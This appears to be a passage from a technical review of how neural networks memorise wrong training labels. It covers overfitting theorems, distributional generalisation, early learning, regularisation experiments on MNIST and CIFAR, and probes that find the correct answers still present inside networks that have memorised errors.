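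Ordinary image datasets do not come close to meeting the last of the three conditions. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while the square of the number of training images (50,000) is 2.5 billion. For a related type of network, *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) reduces the requirement to a number of dimensions proportional to the number of examples, and proves that both benign and harmful overfitting can occur in that setting. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks still concerns data with far more dimensions than examples.

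Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, studied a linear classifier separating two overlapping clouds of points. They kept the number of weights at a fixed multiple of the number of examples. Fitting every example did no harm when the labels were correct, but with flipped labels the error on new inputs stayed above a positive constant at every sample size. The constant in their theorem shrinks rapidly as the number of weights per example grows.

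### The smallest network that fits every label

Those proofs cover two-layer networks and linear classifiers. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved a result for deep networks in which the number of dimensions is neither very low nor very high. They considered a learner that searches for the network with the fewest weights that fits every given label. The theorem has these conditions:

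- Inputs are strings of d zeros and ones, every connection in the network has weight 0 or 1, and every unit outputs 0 or 1.
- A fixed "teacher" network of the same kind determines the true labels, and each label is wrong with probability r, which is less than one half.
- No input appears in the training set with both labels.
- The number of examples, N, is much larger than d² log d and than a power of the teacher's size. If all inputs are equally likely, it is also much smaller than 2^(d/2).
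- The learner's network has a fixed depth of at least 16 layers.

When the errors are independent of the inputs, the network's expected disagreement with fresh noisy labels tends to 2r(1 − r) as N grows. At 15% noise that is 25.5%, the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule.

The proof sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest network against a lower limit on the information it must contain. One way to fit all the labels is to copy the teacher, add a part that memorises which labels are wrong, and reverse the teacher's answer for those examples. The memorising part needs about H(r) weights for each training example, where

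H(r) = r log₂(1/r) + (1 − r) log₂(1/(1 − r))

At 15% noise, H(r) is 0.61. Each weight is a single bit, so the smallest network can store about 0.61 bits per example.

Now suppose that the network misclassifies a share q of new inputs. To fit a training set in which a share r of the labels are wrong, it must contain, roughly, at least this many bits per example:

r log₂(1/q) + (1 − r) log₂(1/(1 − q))

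This is lowest when q = r, where it equals H(r). If the network erred on only 1% of new inputs, it would need about 1.01 bits per example, which is more than the smallest network can store. Confining each wrong label to its own training example takes extra weights because the network has to pick out that example precisely. The smallest network also gives wrong labels to nearby inputs, so its error on new inputs is close to r.

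Harel and colleagues proved the same limit for a network chosen at random from all those that fit the labels, even if it has far more weights than examples. *Deep lifts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that predict numbers. Its error bound has a floor that rises in proportion to the share of corrupted labels. Neither the smallest network nor a random one comes from gradient descent, so these results do not directly describe ordinary training. Harel and colleagues also acknowledge that their result requires a depth and width that may be impractical for real datasets.

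### Distributional generalisation

These theorems cover how many errors a network makes on new data but not which inputs it gets wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal addressed this gap with distributional generalisation, which uses tests applied to an input together with the network's output for it. One such test is whether the input is a cat and the network called it an object. A classifier generalises distributionally for a family of tests if each test has about the same average on the training set as on new inputs. Ordinary generalisation is the special case with a single test, whether the output is wrong.

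If a network fits its training labels exactly, distributional generalisation implies that its outputs on new inputs are distributed like the noisy labels, not the true ones.

This cannot hold for every possible test, because a network cannot match patterns that it is unable to detect. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore defined a distinguishable feature as any way of grouping inputs that the same training procedure could learn, with an error of at most ε on new inputs, from the same number of examples labelled by group. Their feature-calibration conjecture is that, if a network fits all its labels, then for every distinguishable feature the distribution of pairs of group and network output on new inputs differs from the distribution of pairs of group and given label by at most ε. They measure the difference by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give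 to the same event.

In an experiment that illustrates the conjecture, they labelled 30% of the training cats as objects, and the network, a Wide ResNet, then classified about 30% of test cats as objects. It could instead have made few errors on any class, since only 3% of all the training labels were wrong, or spread its errors over all the animals. The best prediction for every test cat was still "animal", because 70% of the training cats had that label.

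This result is stronger than the conjecture requires. The same type of network learns the ten CIFAR-10 classes with an error of about 4%, so ε is about 0.04 for the division into classes. A network that classified every cat correctly would differ from the noisy labels by 0.03, so it would also satisfy the conjecture.

Other experiments test it more severely. In one, the researchers gave each label a 50% chance of staying the same and chances of 30% and 20% of changing to two other classes. On test images, the trained network confused the same pairs of classes at close to the injected rates. A network that ignored the noise would have differed from those rates by about 0.5. In another experiment, they relabelled one class as another with a probability ranging from 0 to 1. The rate at which the network made this error on test images rose roughly in step with that probability, whereas the best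 possible classifier for the noisy labels would never make the error below 50% and always make it above 50%.

Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture only for the nearest-neighbour rule. The proof has one extra condition, that the closest training example to a random new input is itself distributed almost like a random input. This fails if a few training examples are the closest ones to a large share of new inputs. Given the condition, the argument takes two steps:

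1. The feature is distinguishable for the nearest-neighbour rule, so a new input and its closest training example are in the same group except with probability ε. The input's group can therefore stand in for the neighbour's with little error.
2. The neighbour is distributed like a random input, so its group and its label occur together about as often as in the data as a whole.

The neighbour of a new cat is therefore nearly always a cat, and 30% of cats are labelled "object". The proof does not assume a very large training set. It does not explain why a neural network should behave the same way, which remains an open question.

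### Exceptions to the conjecture

A fully connected network, a simpler design than a ResNet, reproduced the pattern less well. It misclassifies about 37% of CIFAR-10 test images even when trained on the correct labels, so it cannot reliably tell cats from other animals, and class is not a distinguishable feature for it. The conjecture allows for this failure.

Ensembles are an exception. Nakkiran and Bansal mislabelled 40% of the zeros in MNIST as ones and trained 100 kernel classifiers on different samples. For a typical test digit, the classifiers' outputs were split in nearly the same proportions as the noisy labels for its class, with an average difference of 0.036. Which zeros a particular classifier gets wrong therefore depends largely on its training sample, and a majority vote of the classifiers is usually right. Ensembles of neural networks that each fit every wrong label also behaved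 much more like the best possible classifier than their members did.

The high-dimensional theorem of Kornowski and colleagues also conflicts with the conjecture. A feature that puts all inputs in one group is distinguishable with no error, so the conjecture implies that the network should output −1 for a share r of new inputs. Under the theorem, it almost never does. Nakkiran and Bansal restrict their conjecture to "natural" distributions, which they do not define, and random points on a sphere may not count. Their experiments used real images and tabular data, to which the benign theorems do not apply.

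### Stopping before interpolation

If training stops early, the network has not fitted all the wrong labels, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce them in full. In the cat experiment, an early-stopped network labelled fewer than 30% of the cats as objects in both the training and test sets. Nakkiran and Bansal followed another network as it trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen confusions. Its confusions on the training and test images stayed close throughout, and both increased as it fitted more of the noise. For early-stopped networks, they propose a looser conjecture that training and test confusions match for many ways of grouping the inputs, but they do not specify which.

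If this is right, a network that has memorised half of the mislabelled cats, and so classifies about 15% of all training cats as objects, should also classify about 15% of new cats as objects. Stopping training early would then reduce both memorisation and class-level repetition of the errors.

Mallinar and colleagues found the same difference on photographs of house numbers sorted into two classes. Networks stopped at the best point in training had low error even at sizeable noise rates, and their error approached zero as the training set grew. The error of networks that fitted every label soon stopped falling. For their linear classifier, Wen and colleagues proved that the error at some point in training approaches zero as the sample grows, but that it later rises to a level that stays above zero. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. Validation accuracy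 rose, fluctuated and then fell sharply, and it fell more steeply with more noise.

### Later tests

*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) proposed a similar idea before Nakkiran and Bansal's paper. It claimed that, under class-conditional noise, a network's predictions on new data have the same distribution as the noisy labels. For two classes and 15% noise, the predictions would match the noisy labels 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of the time, which is again the nearest-neighbour figure.

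Nakkiran and Bansal also conjectured that two networks trained on separate samples agree with each other about as often as either is right. Two nearest-neighbour rules that are independently wrong on 15% of inputs fit this pattern, since they disagree with each other 25.5% of the time, as often as either disagrees with a fresh noisy label. Two networks that overfitted benignly would almost always agree with each other, but each would still match only 85% of the noisy labels. Researchers can therefore look for benign overfitting without knowing any true labels by comparing the networks' agreement rate with the rate at which each matches noisy labels.

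*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proved that disagreement equals test error if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that when 70% of them choose a class, it is the given label 70% of the time. But Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that this calibration can deteriorate as networks disagree more. Disagreement would then be least reliable as a guide to error where error is highest.

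In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) dispute the broader idea that training and test behaviour match. With standard training, a network can do well on a small group of training examples and much worse on the same group in new data. They show that differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the result, bounds the gap between training and test averages for every measure, including those that compare the output with the given label. r(M − Q) is one such gap, so a strong enough privacy guarantee rules out a network that memorises most errors and repeats few. Ordinary training has no such limit, and the nearest-neighbour rule at 15% noise has a gap of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13.

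### Errors that follow the input

For class-conditional noise, distributional generalisation predicts that Q should be close to the probability of that kind of error, provided the network has interpolated and can learn the classes well. That is about 0.40 under 40% pair-flip noise, and about 0.04 under 40% symmetric noise with ten classes. Rączkowska and colleagues measured a near-zero Q for pair-flip noise, far below the value predicted for a network that had fitted all its labels.

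There is much less theory about errors that depend on the input. Kornowski and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, assume that the flips are independent of the inputs. Harel and colleagues allow arbitrary errors, but they prove only that disagreement with noisy labels is at most 1 − 2^(−H(r)), or about 34.5% at 15% noise. This bound permits both a network that repeats every error and makes no others (0% disagreement) and one that repeats no errors and is otherwise perfect (15% disagreement).

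Under the feature calibration conjecture, whether a network repeats wrong labels depends on whether it can learn to recognise the mislabelled examples. Suppose that annotators mislabel the 300 blurriest of 1,000 cats and no others. If the network can learn to pick out those 300 from examples, the conjecture implies that it will misclassify nearly all similar cats, and Q will be close to 1. If it can recognise cats but not the blurry group, the conjecture implies only that it will misclassify about 30% of cats, not which ones. Nakkiran and Bansal injected only errors that depended on the class, so they did not test either case. To apply the conjecture to real annotators, one would first have to find out whether a network can learn which examples they mislabel.

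Even "benign" overfitting can repeat such errors. Mallinar and colleagues call overfitting benign when the network reaches the lowest possible error against the given labels. If 60% of low-contrast dogs are labelled "cat", the classifier with the lowest such error calls all of them cats. A network that overfitted benignly would therefore repeat every one of the annotators' mistakes on those pictures, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule would repeat about 60% of them.

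## Injected errors: when a network memorises them

To see when a network memorises wrong labels, researchers usually inject the errors themselves, changing a chosen share of the training labels by a fixed rule and recording the changes. After each epoch, they compute M, the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network outputs the wrong label it was given, and R, the share for which it outputs the true label. They leave the test labels unchanged, so test accuracy shows whether the network is getting better or worse at the real task.

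### Correct labels first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn the patterns in correctly labelled data before they fit wrong labels. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Validation accuracy peaked while the networks' predictions still differed from many of the training labels, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

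The researchers also tested whether some examples are easier than others. They trained a network 100 times for one epoch each, changing the starting weights and the order of examples every time. On real data, the network got many of the same examples right every time, which suggests that one pass is enough to learn whatever the easy examples have in common. When the labels or the images were random, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

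As the networks began to fit random labels, their predictions became more fragile. The researchers searched around each validation image for an almost identical one that the network classified differently, and the share of images with such a neighbour rose greatly. Zhang and colleagues had shown that standard techniques against overfitting do not reliably prevent memorising, but Arpit and colleagues showed that these techniques can slow it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked best and did little harm to accuracy on real data.

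These experiments tracked accuracy over the whole training set, which mixes correct and wrong labels. Liu, Razavian and colleagues plotted correctly and wrongly labelled images separately in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020). They trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network at first predicted the true label for many of the mislabelled images, but later memorised their wrong labels.

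### Why the gradient favours correct labels at first

Liu and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier, which only multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Their data consist of two clouds of points in d dimensions, one centred at a vector v of length 1 and the other at −v. The best classifier checks which side of the midpoint between the clouds a new point is on, measured along v. With probability Δ, they replace each label with a coin flip, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels is wrong.

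The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For class c it is

gradient = average over all examples of input × (predicted probability of c − label for c)

The label for c is 1 if the example's given label is c and 0 otherwise. The bracket determines how hard each example pulls on the weights, and the pull is strong when the prediction is far from the given label. With 20% wrong labels, training goes roughly as follows:

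1. The starting weights are random, so the classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.5 and every example pulls with a strength of 0.5. Along v, the correct labels pull one way with a total of 0.8 × 0.5 and the wrong labels pull the other way with 0.2 × 0.5. The correct labels win, and the weights turn towards v.
2. The classifier soon puts almost every point in the right cloud. This includes the mislabelled points, because nothing about their position distinguishes them from the others. R is now close to 1.
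3. The classifier grows more confident. When it gives the true class a probability of 0.8, a correctly labelled example pulls with a strength of only 0.2 and a mislabelled one with 0.8. Along v the two sides now balance, since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8.
4. The remaining pull is in the other directions, where each point has its own random offset from the centre of its cloud. A mislabelled example pulls four times as hard there as a correct one. If there are enough dimensions, the weights can use these offsets to change the output for the mislabelled points alone, and M rises to 1.

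If the classifier could use only v, it would stop at the third step and never memorise anything.

The theorem confirms this for very large samples and narrow clouds. In the first phase, accuracy on the mislabelled training examples rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%, while the pull of the correct examples shrinks and that of the mislabelled ones grows. With unlimited training, the classifier memorises every wrong label, provided the number of dimensions per example is greater than the share of correct labels. At 20% noise, that means more than 0.8 dimensions per example.

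The gradient of a deep network contains the same bracket, multiplied by how much the network's output changes with each weight. Wrong labels therefore also push a deep network's predictions away from the true class. Liu and colleagues did not prove that the rest of the argument holds for deep networks.

### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues used this analysis to design a training method. Earlier methods had used the network's outputs during early learning to pick out suspicious examples, which they then discarded or relabelled. Early-learning regularisation keeps every example and its given label, and adds a term to the loss:

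loss = cross-entropy + λ × average over all examples of log(1 − p·t)

An extra term, weighted by λ, supplements cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It compares p, the network's current probabilities for an example, with a target t, a running average of its past outputs for the same example. The product p·t is large when the two agree, and a large p·t lowers the loss. Since the network mostly outputs true labels early in training, the targets mostly favour the true labels, and the extra term keeps the network's predictions close to them.

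Suppose there are two classes, and p and t both give an image of a frog a probability of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "cat". If the image is wrongly labelled "cat", cross-entropy pulls the output for "frog" down with a strength of 0.9. The extra term pulls it up with a strength of 0.4λ, so at λ = 2.25 the two cancel and the wrong label has no effect. If the image is correctly labelled "frog", cross-entropy pulls the output up with a strength of only 0.1, and the extra term raises this to 1.0. Correct labels therefore keep influencing the weights at the stage when wrong labels would otherwise dominate.

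On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, the method raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 81.9% to 89.2% at a nominal noise rate of 40%, and from 53.8% to 73.9% at 80%. With 40% noise that depended on the class, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1%. On a dataset of a million clothing photographs whose labels came from sellers' text, the gain was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%. An extended version also uses a second network, averages the weights over training and blends pairs of training images. It performed about as well as DivideMix, the strongest rival method.

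The method depends on the early outputs being right. If the wrong labels follow a pattern that the network learns in its first epochs, the targets will favour those labels, and the extra term will help to reinforce them.

### Training curves on handwritten digits

Baygorrea and Gomes tracked memorisation epoch by epoch in a small network with two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights. They trained it for 200 epochs on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST. Of the 89 main runs, 60 used symmetric noise at six rates from 0% to 100%, ten at each rate. Another 20 used labels that carried no information about the images, and the last nine varied the choice of wrong labels and the starting weights separately. The table gives averages for symmetric noise.

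| Noise rate | R at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when M reaches 0.1 | M at epoch 200 | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 0.979 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 0.957 | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 0.980 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 0.938 | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 0.974 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 0.828 | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 0.962 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network gave the true label to between 83% and 96% of the mislabelled digits, and M was at most 0.03. Its accuracy on the given training labels was 79%, 59%, 39% and 20% at the four noise rates, almost exactly the share of labels that were correct. At the highest noise rate, training accuracy was therefore a poor measure of the network, which still classified more than 80% of the mislabelled digits correctly.

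Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, several epochs before M reached 0.1, so a low M does not guarantee that the network is still improving. M reached 0.5 around epochs 18 to 23 and ended between 0.96 and 0.98.

By epoch 200, test accuracy was close to that of the nearest-neighbour rule, which would score roughly 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% at noise rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The network did a little better at the three lower rates and no better at 80%. This is tempered overfitting, in which memorised errors also damage predictions on new inputs. The network could make these mistakes and still rarely predict the wrong label that noise would give a new digit. At 40% noise it misclassified 34% of the test digits. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, its prediction would match a freshly drawn wrong label for about 4% of the test digits.

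The researchers then made 280 further runs to test how much these results depended on the set-up. They tried stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, instead of Adam, the training algorithm used in the main runs. They also tried a falling learning rate, weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at each step) and 400 epochs of training. Other runs used pair-flip noise or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Under symmetric noise, test accuracy after 200 epochs was on average 36 to 40 percentage points lower than at the best epoch, whichever of these settings they used. Under pair-flip noise, at rates of up to 40%, it was 18 to 20 points lower.

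None of the main runs with wrong labels reached interpolation, which the researchers defined as 99.9% accuracy on the given labels. Every run with stochastic gradient descent and momentum did, typically after 113 to 122 epochs with wrong labels and 18 with correct ones. These runs lost about as much test accuracy as the main runs, so fitting the last few per cent of the wrong labels made little difference to test accuracy. All 369 runs used the same small network design, and the researchers do not claim that the timings apply to other designs or to human errors.

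### The held-out check

Baygorrea and Gomes also drew new labels for the 10,000 test digits using the same noise rule. The memorisation information for these digits stayed within 0.0034 of zero after correction for sampling bias, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 on the training set.

Symmetric noise guarantees the result on the test digits, because a handwritten 7 is equally likely to get each wrong label whatever the network outputs. The result would be the same if the network had memorised nothing or called every 7 a 1.

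The check therefore tests the measurement method, not the network. A value well away from zero would have suggested an error in the code or a poor correction for bias. The researchers make the same point. They also checked the calibration of their significance test, which in theory should give a false alarm in 5% of runs but did so in 6.8% on average.

Held-out data can show whether a network repeats errors on particular inputs only if those errors depend on the input. Under symmetric noise, the fall in test accuracy is better evidence of how memorising the errors affected the network.

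### When every label is wrong

Early in training, a network learns what the labels of similar inputs have in common, which need not be correct. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every training label with a wrong one, the only pattern left was that no image had its true label, so no 7 was labelled 7. Test accuracy was below chance from the first epoch and ended at 0.5%. On Fashion-MNIST it ended at 1.6%.

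They compared this with labels drawn at random from all ten classes, and with the original labels shuffled among the images. Neither kind gives any information about the image, and test accuracy was 10.1% in both cases. These labels were also harder to memorise. By epoch 200 the network had memorised 86% of the random labels and 88% of the shuffled ones, compared with 96% when every label was wrong.

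Whether a network learns the true label early in training therefore depends on how common that label is among similar examples. At 80% symmetric noise, 20% of the 7s still have the label 7 and about 9% have each of the other labels, which was enough for the network to reach 86.3% accuracy on test digits. Above 90% noise, the true label is the rarest, and the network learns not to predict it.

### Wrong labels fitted before correct ones

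Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order on arithmetic. Their main task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network treats each of the 113 possible answers as a class. They trained two-layer networks on half of all 12,769 sums and replaced the answers of some training sums with random wrong ones. In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong answers rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with four training algorithms, and the gap was wider when there were fewer wrong answers.

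The arithmetic runs used full-batch training, which computes the gradient from the entire training set at every step, so an epoch was a single update of the weights. The digit experiments used batches of 256 images, so an epoch was about 235 updates. The first 200 epochs of the arithmetic runs therefore contained fewer updates than one epoch on the digits.

Liu and Lu explain the order by measuring how much an update reduces the loss on the correct answers and on the wrong ones. At the start of training, the two groups pull the weights in partly conflicting directions. The loss still falls on both, but it falls faster per example on the wrong answers. They argue that this effect weakens or disappears with small batches because each update uses different wrong answers, so the push towards any one of them does not build up.

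They also report the effect on MNIST with full-batch training. When 5% of the labels were wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. When 20% were wrong, it matched 10.75% and 2.89%. After the second epoch, it matched between 46% and 48% of the correct labels and about 6% of the wrong ones.

Chance would produce these digit figures. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a network that misclassifies 97% of all digits will match a wrong label 10.8% of the time (97% divided by nine). The same calculation for the second epoch gives 6.0% and 5.8%, close to the 6.47% and 5.71% that Liu and Lu measured. So the digit experiment provides no evidence that the network memorised wrong labels first. Chance cannot explain the arithmetic result, because a random match there has a probability of less than 1% and the networks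 went on to fit all of the wrong answers.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical account of the arithmetic case in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. With remainders after division by 5, for example, adding 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 2 gives the answers 2, 3, 4, 0 and 1. Each answer occurs once, so knowing that the first number is 2 does not help to predict the answer. Random answers lack this balance. Two sums that start with 2 may by chance have the same wrong answer, and the network can then lower its loss by linking 2 directly to that answer. According to the theory, such coincidences dominate the first updates because they involve only one of the two input numbers.

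The correct sums share a rule, but it involves both numbers, and the network finds it slowly. The network first memorises correct and wrong answers alike, and its accuracy on unseen sums improves only much later, a delay called grokking. Full-batch training alone does not cause the reversal, since Liu and colleagues' theorem about the two clouds also assumes full-batch training. In their setting, the correct examples all pull in one simple direction from the first step.

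Early learning thus requires the true label to be more common among similar inputs than any single wrong label, and the network to be able to detect the similarity almost from the start. Digits and photographs with moderate symmetric noise meet both conditions. Modular addition fails the second. A dataset in which every label is wrong fails the first, and instance-dependent noise can also fail it if most inputs of some recognisable kind carry the same wrong label.

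Regularisation can produce a similar result without early learning. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the sums, with random answers for a tenth of them, and varied the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training answer and got none of the unseen sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it reproduced nearly all the training answers, both correct and wrong, and got nearly all the unseen sums right. At 0.0005, it gave the right answers to the sums that had wrong answers in training, and at 0.001 it failed to learn at all.

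### Memorising without losing accuracy

In the run with the weakest non-zero weight decay, M was close to 1 and the network still applied the rule to unseen sums, so memorising need not reduce accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, 2026) looked for the same effect in image networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 2,800 CIFAR-10 pictures of each, plus 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Throughout training, they measured how many of the car labels the network had fitted and how well it classified new cats and dogs.

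The small and shallow networks got worse on new cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks, the standard type for images, hardly got worse. They did best after fitting every car label, so stopping training early would not have helped. The digit network of Baygorrea and Gomes, with only two hidden layers, behaved like the shallow ones.

The researchers explain how this is possible for a simpler method that compares each new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. In high dimensions, this measure splits into two parts. One part carries the rule that the examples share. The other changes the output for a single training example and leaves new inputs almost unaffected. The ratio between the parts determines what happens during training:

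- If the individual part is weak, the method has to fit the random labels through the shared part. Its error on new inputs falls and then rises, so stopping early helps.
- If the individual part is strong, the error falls all the way to interpolation, but the method makes too little use of the shared rule and ends up worse than it could have been.
- At the boundary between these cases, the error at interpolation is lower than at any earlier time, and lower than that of any other similarity measure in the family that they studied.

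Why large neural networks should end up near that boundary is an open question.

The experiment with cars is a weak test of whether memorised errors spread, because all the random labels were on cars and the researchers tested the networks only on cats and dogs. Under Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture, a network that can recognise cars would repeat the noise on new cars but not on cats and dogs, so good accuracy on cats and dogs is compatible with it. The researchers therefore ran a control with the random labels on cats and dogs instead, and again the larger networks lost little accuracy after fitting them. This is harder to reconcile with the results of Wen and colleagues, who trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that its validation accuracy fell sharply as it fitted 10% to 40% flipped labels. The control had only two classes and a small training set, and either difference could account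 for the conflict.

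## Inside the network: what remains after memorising

A network that has memorised "pendant lamp" for one mislabelled dome may still get the next dome right. Fitting the wrong label may have changed how the network processes all domes, or only its answer for that listing. Test accuracy doesn't show which happened, because it measures only the final output. A network with poor test accuracy might still separate the classes correctly in its inner layers and go wrong only in the last step.

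### What a probe can show

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one layer's activations as input. Researchers freeze the network, run labelled examples through it, train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, and test the probe on new examples.

If the probe does well, the layer contains information about the classes in a form that a simple method can use. This does not prove that the network uses the information, or even that it learned it. Pixels alone are enough to identify most handwritten digits, and much of that information survives in a network with random weights, so running the same probe on an untrained network is a useful control. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that this type of probe cannot read.

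The labels researchers use to build the probe also matter. A probe built on true labels has information that the network never had. A probe built on the noisy training labels has no such advantage, so if it beats the network on new examples, the network was making poor use of the information in its layers.

### Image networks trained on random errors

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, built probes of the second kind. They trained several image networks on randomly corrupted labels until the networks fitted at least 99% of them, or for 500 epochs. The noise rates are nominal, so with ten classes 80% noise means that 72% of the labels were wrong. Their probe works in three steps:

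1. For each given label, collect the activations of all the training images that carry it, and find the main directions in which those activations vary. Keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variation.
2. For a new image, measure the angle between its activations and the space that each class's directions span.
3. Output the class with the smallest angle.

The table compares the accuracy of the network and the probe on test images with true labels. The probe's figures are for the layer where it was most accurate.

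| Network and dataset | Network, original labels | Network, 40% noise | Probe, 40% noise | Network, 80% noise | Probe, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.9% | 73.3% | 96.5% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 61.4% | 81.9% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 18.3% | 29.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% |
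| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

The probe was more accurate than the network in every row, in some cases by 20 to 50 points. Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy favours the probe slightly, but it cannot explain gaps that large.

At 80% noise, the probe classified MNIST digits better from a fully connected network with random weights than from the trained one. The largest gap, from 32.1% to 83.4%, therefore reflects how easy digits are to tell apart more than anything the network learned. In most of the other cases, the probe did better on at least one layer of the trained network than on the untrained network. Training on many wrong labels had made those layers more useful for recognising the true classes, even though the network's own answers were poor.

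The probe probably does well because it describes each class by what thousands of images have in common, so random errors largely cancel out, as they do in a large vote among neighbours. The network, however, has to reproduce each label separately. A later experiment fits this explanation. Logistic regression, a standard probe that learns by fitting the noisy labels, did worse than the angle-based probe in many layers. In most networks, its accuracy in at least one layer also declined along with the network's own.

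Ketha and Ramaswamy also built the probe using true labels. On a network that had fitted entirely random labels for MNIST, this probe reached 95% accuracy on test digits, while the network itself scored 9.8%. The layers had kept the differences between digits even though the random labels did not depend on them. On CIFAR-100, the same test gave only 4%.

These results are for new images. On the mislabelled training images, the probe built on noisy labels recovered the true class much less often for harder datasets. It did so for 66% to 81% of them on Fashion-MNIST, depending on the noise rate, but for less than 6% with a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on CIFAR-100. Some of these failures may come from the probe's own memorising, since each mislabelled image helped define the space for its wrong class.

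### Repairing the last layer

If the information is in the last hidden layer, changing only the output weights might be enough to recover it. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. Their first probe uses squares of the activations, which a network's output layer cannot compute, so they designed a linear probe with one direction for each class. The linear probe often matched or beat the first, especially at high noise rates.

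The output step of a network also has one list of weights for each class. The researchers replaced these weights with the probe's directions and set the biases to zero, without further training or any true labels. Test accuracy rose immediately in many of the networks. Where the researchers plotted training accuracy, it generally fell to about the share of labels that were correct, as expected if the edited network had stopped giving the memorised answers. The output weights therefore caused much of the damage in these networks. When the researchers made the edit at epoch 40 and resumed training on the noisy labels, test accuracy often fell again.

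The method did not work well for ResNet-18, the most modern design tested. Editing its output weights often made it worse, particularly at low noise rates. The first probe did best on the network's early layers, which produce 16,384 numbers for each image, and its accuracy there changed little as the network trained. At high noise rates, the probe's accuracy was above the network's best early-stopping accuracy even before training began. So the probe's advantage on ResNet-18 came mostly from information in the images that the early layers passed on.

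### Right answers inside language models

In *Reason to Rote*, the researchers looked for the right answer to the very examples whose wrong answers a model had memorised. They trained small language models from scratch on two tasks, with 5% of the training answers wrong:

- In the first task, the model adds two four-digit numbers. In each wrong answer, every digit differs from the correct one.
- In the second, it answers questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question of this kind, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen.

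By the end of training, both models repeated nearly all the wrong answers they had been trained on and still answered nearly all new questions correctly.

The researchers considered whether the model skips the calculation for a memorised example and retrieves the stored answer, or always calculates the right answer and then overrides it. If the model skipped the calculation, the right answer should not be detectable in its activations.

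For the sums, the test was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer's activations to get the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. The method has no weights to train, so it cannot memorise answers. In the second-to-last layer, it gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. For the questions about people, a linear probe on a middle layer identified the right person more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

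The results favour the second hypothesis, although the calculation may be incomplete when the override happens. Adding only the leading digits of the two numbers and ignoring any carry gives the correct first digit about half the time.

A probe cannot show whether the model needs the right intermediate result to produce the wrong answer, so the researchers also removed information from the activations. They trained linear probes to detect the person in the middle of the chain (Drew), then deleted the directions the probes relied on until the probes' accuracy fell below 10%. The model became substantially less likely to give its memorised answers, though the effect on new questions was larger. This is surprising because the wrong answers were random names, which the model could have stored without working out who Adam's mentor was.

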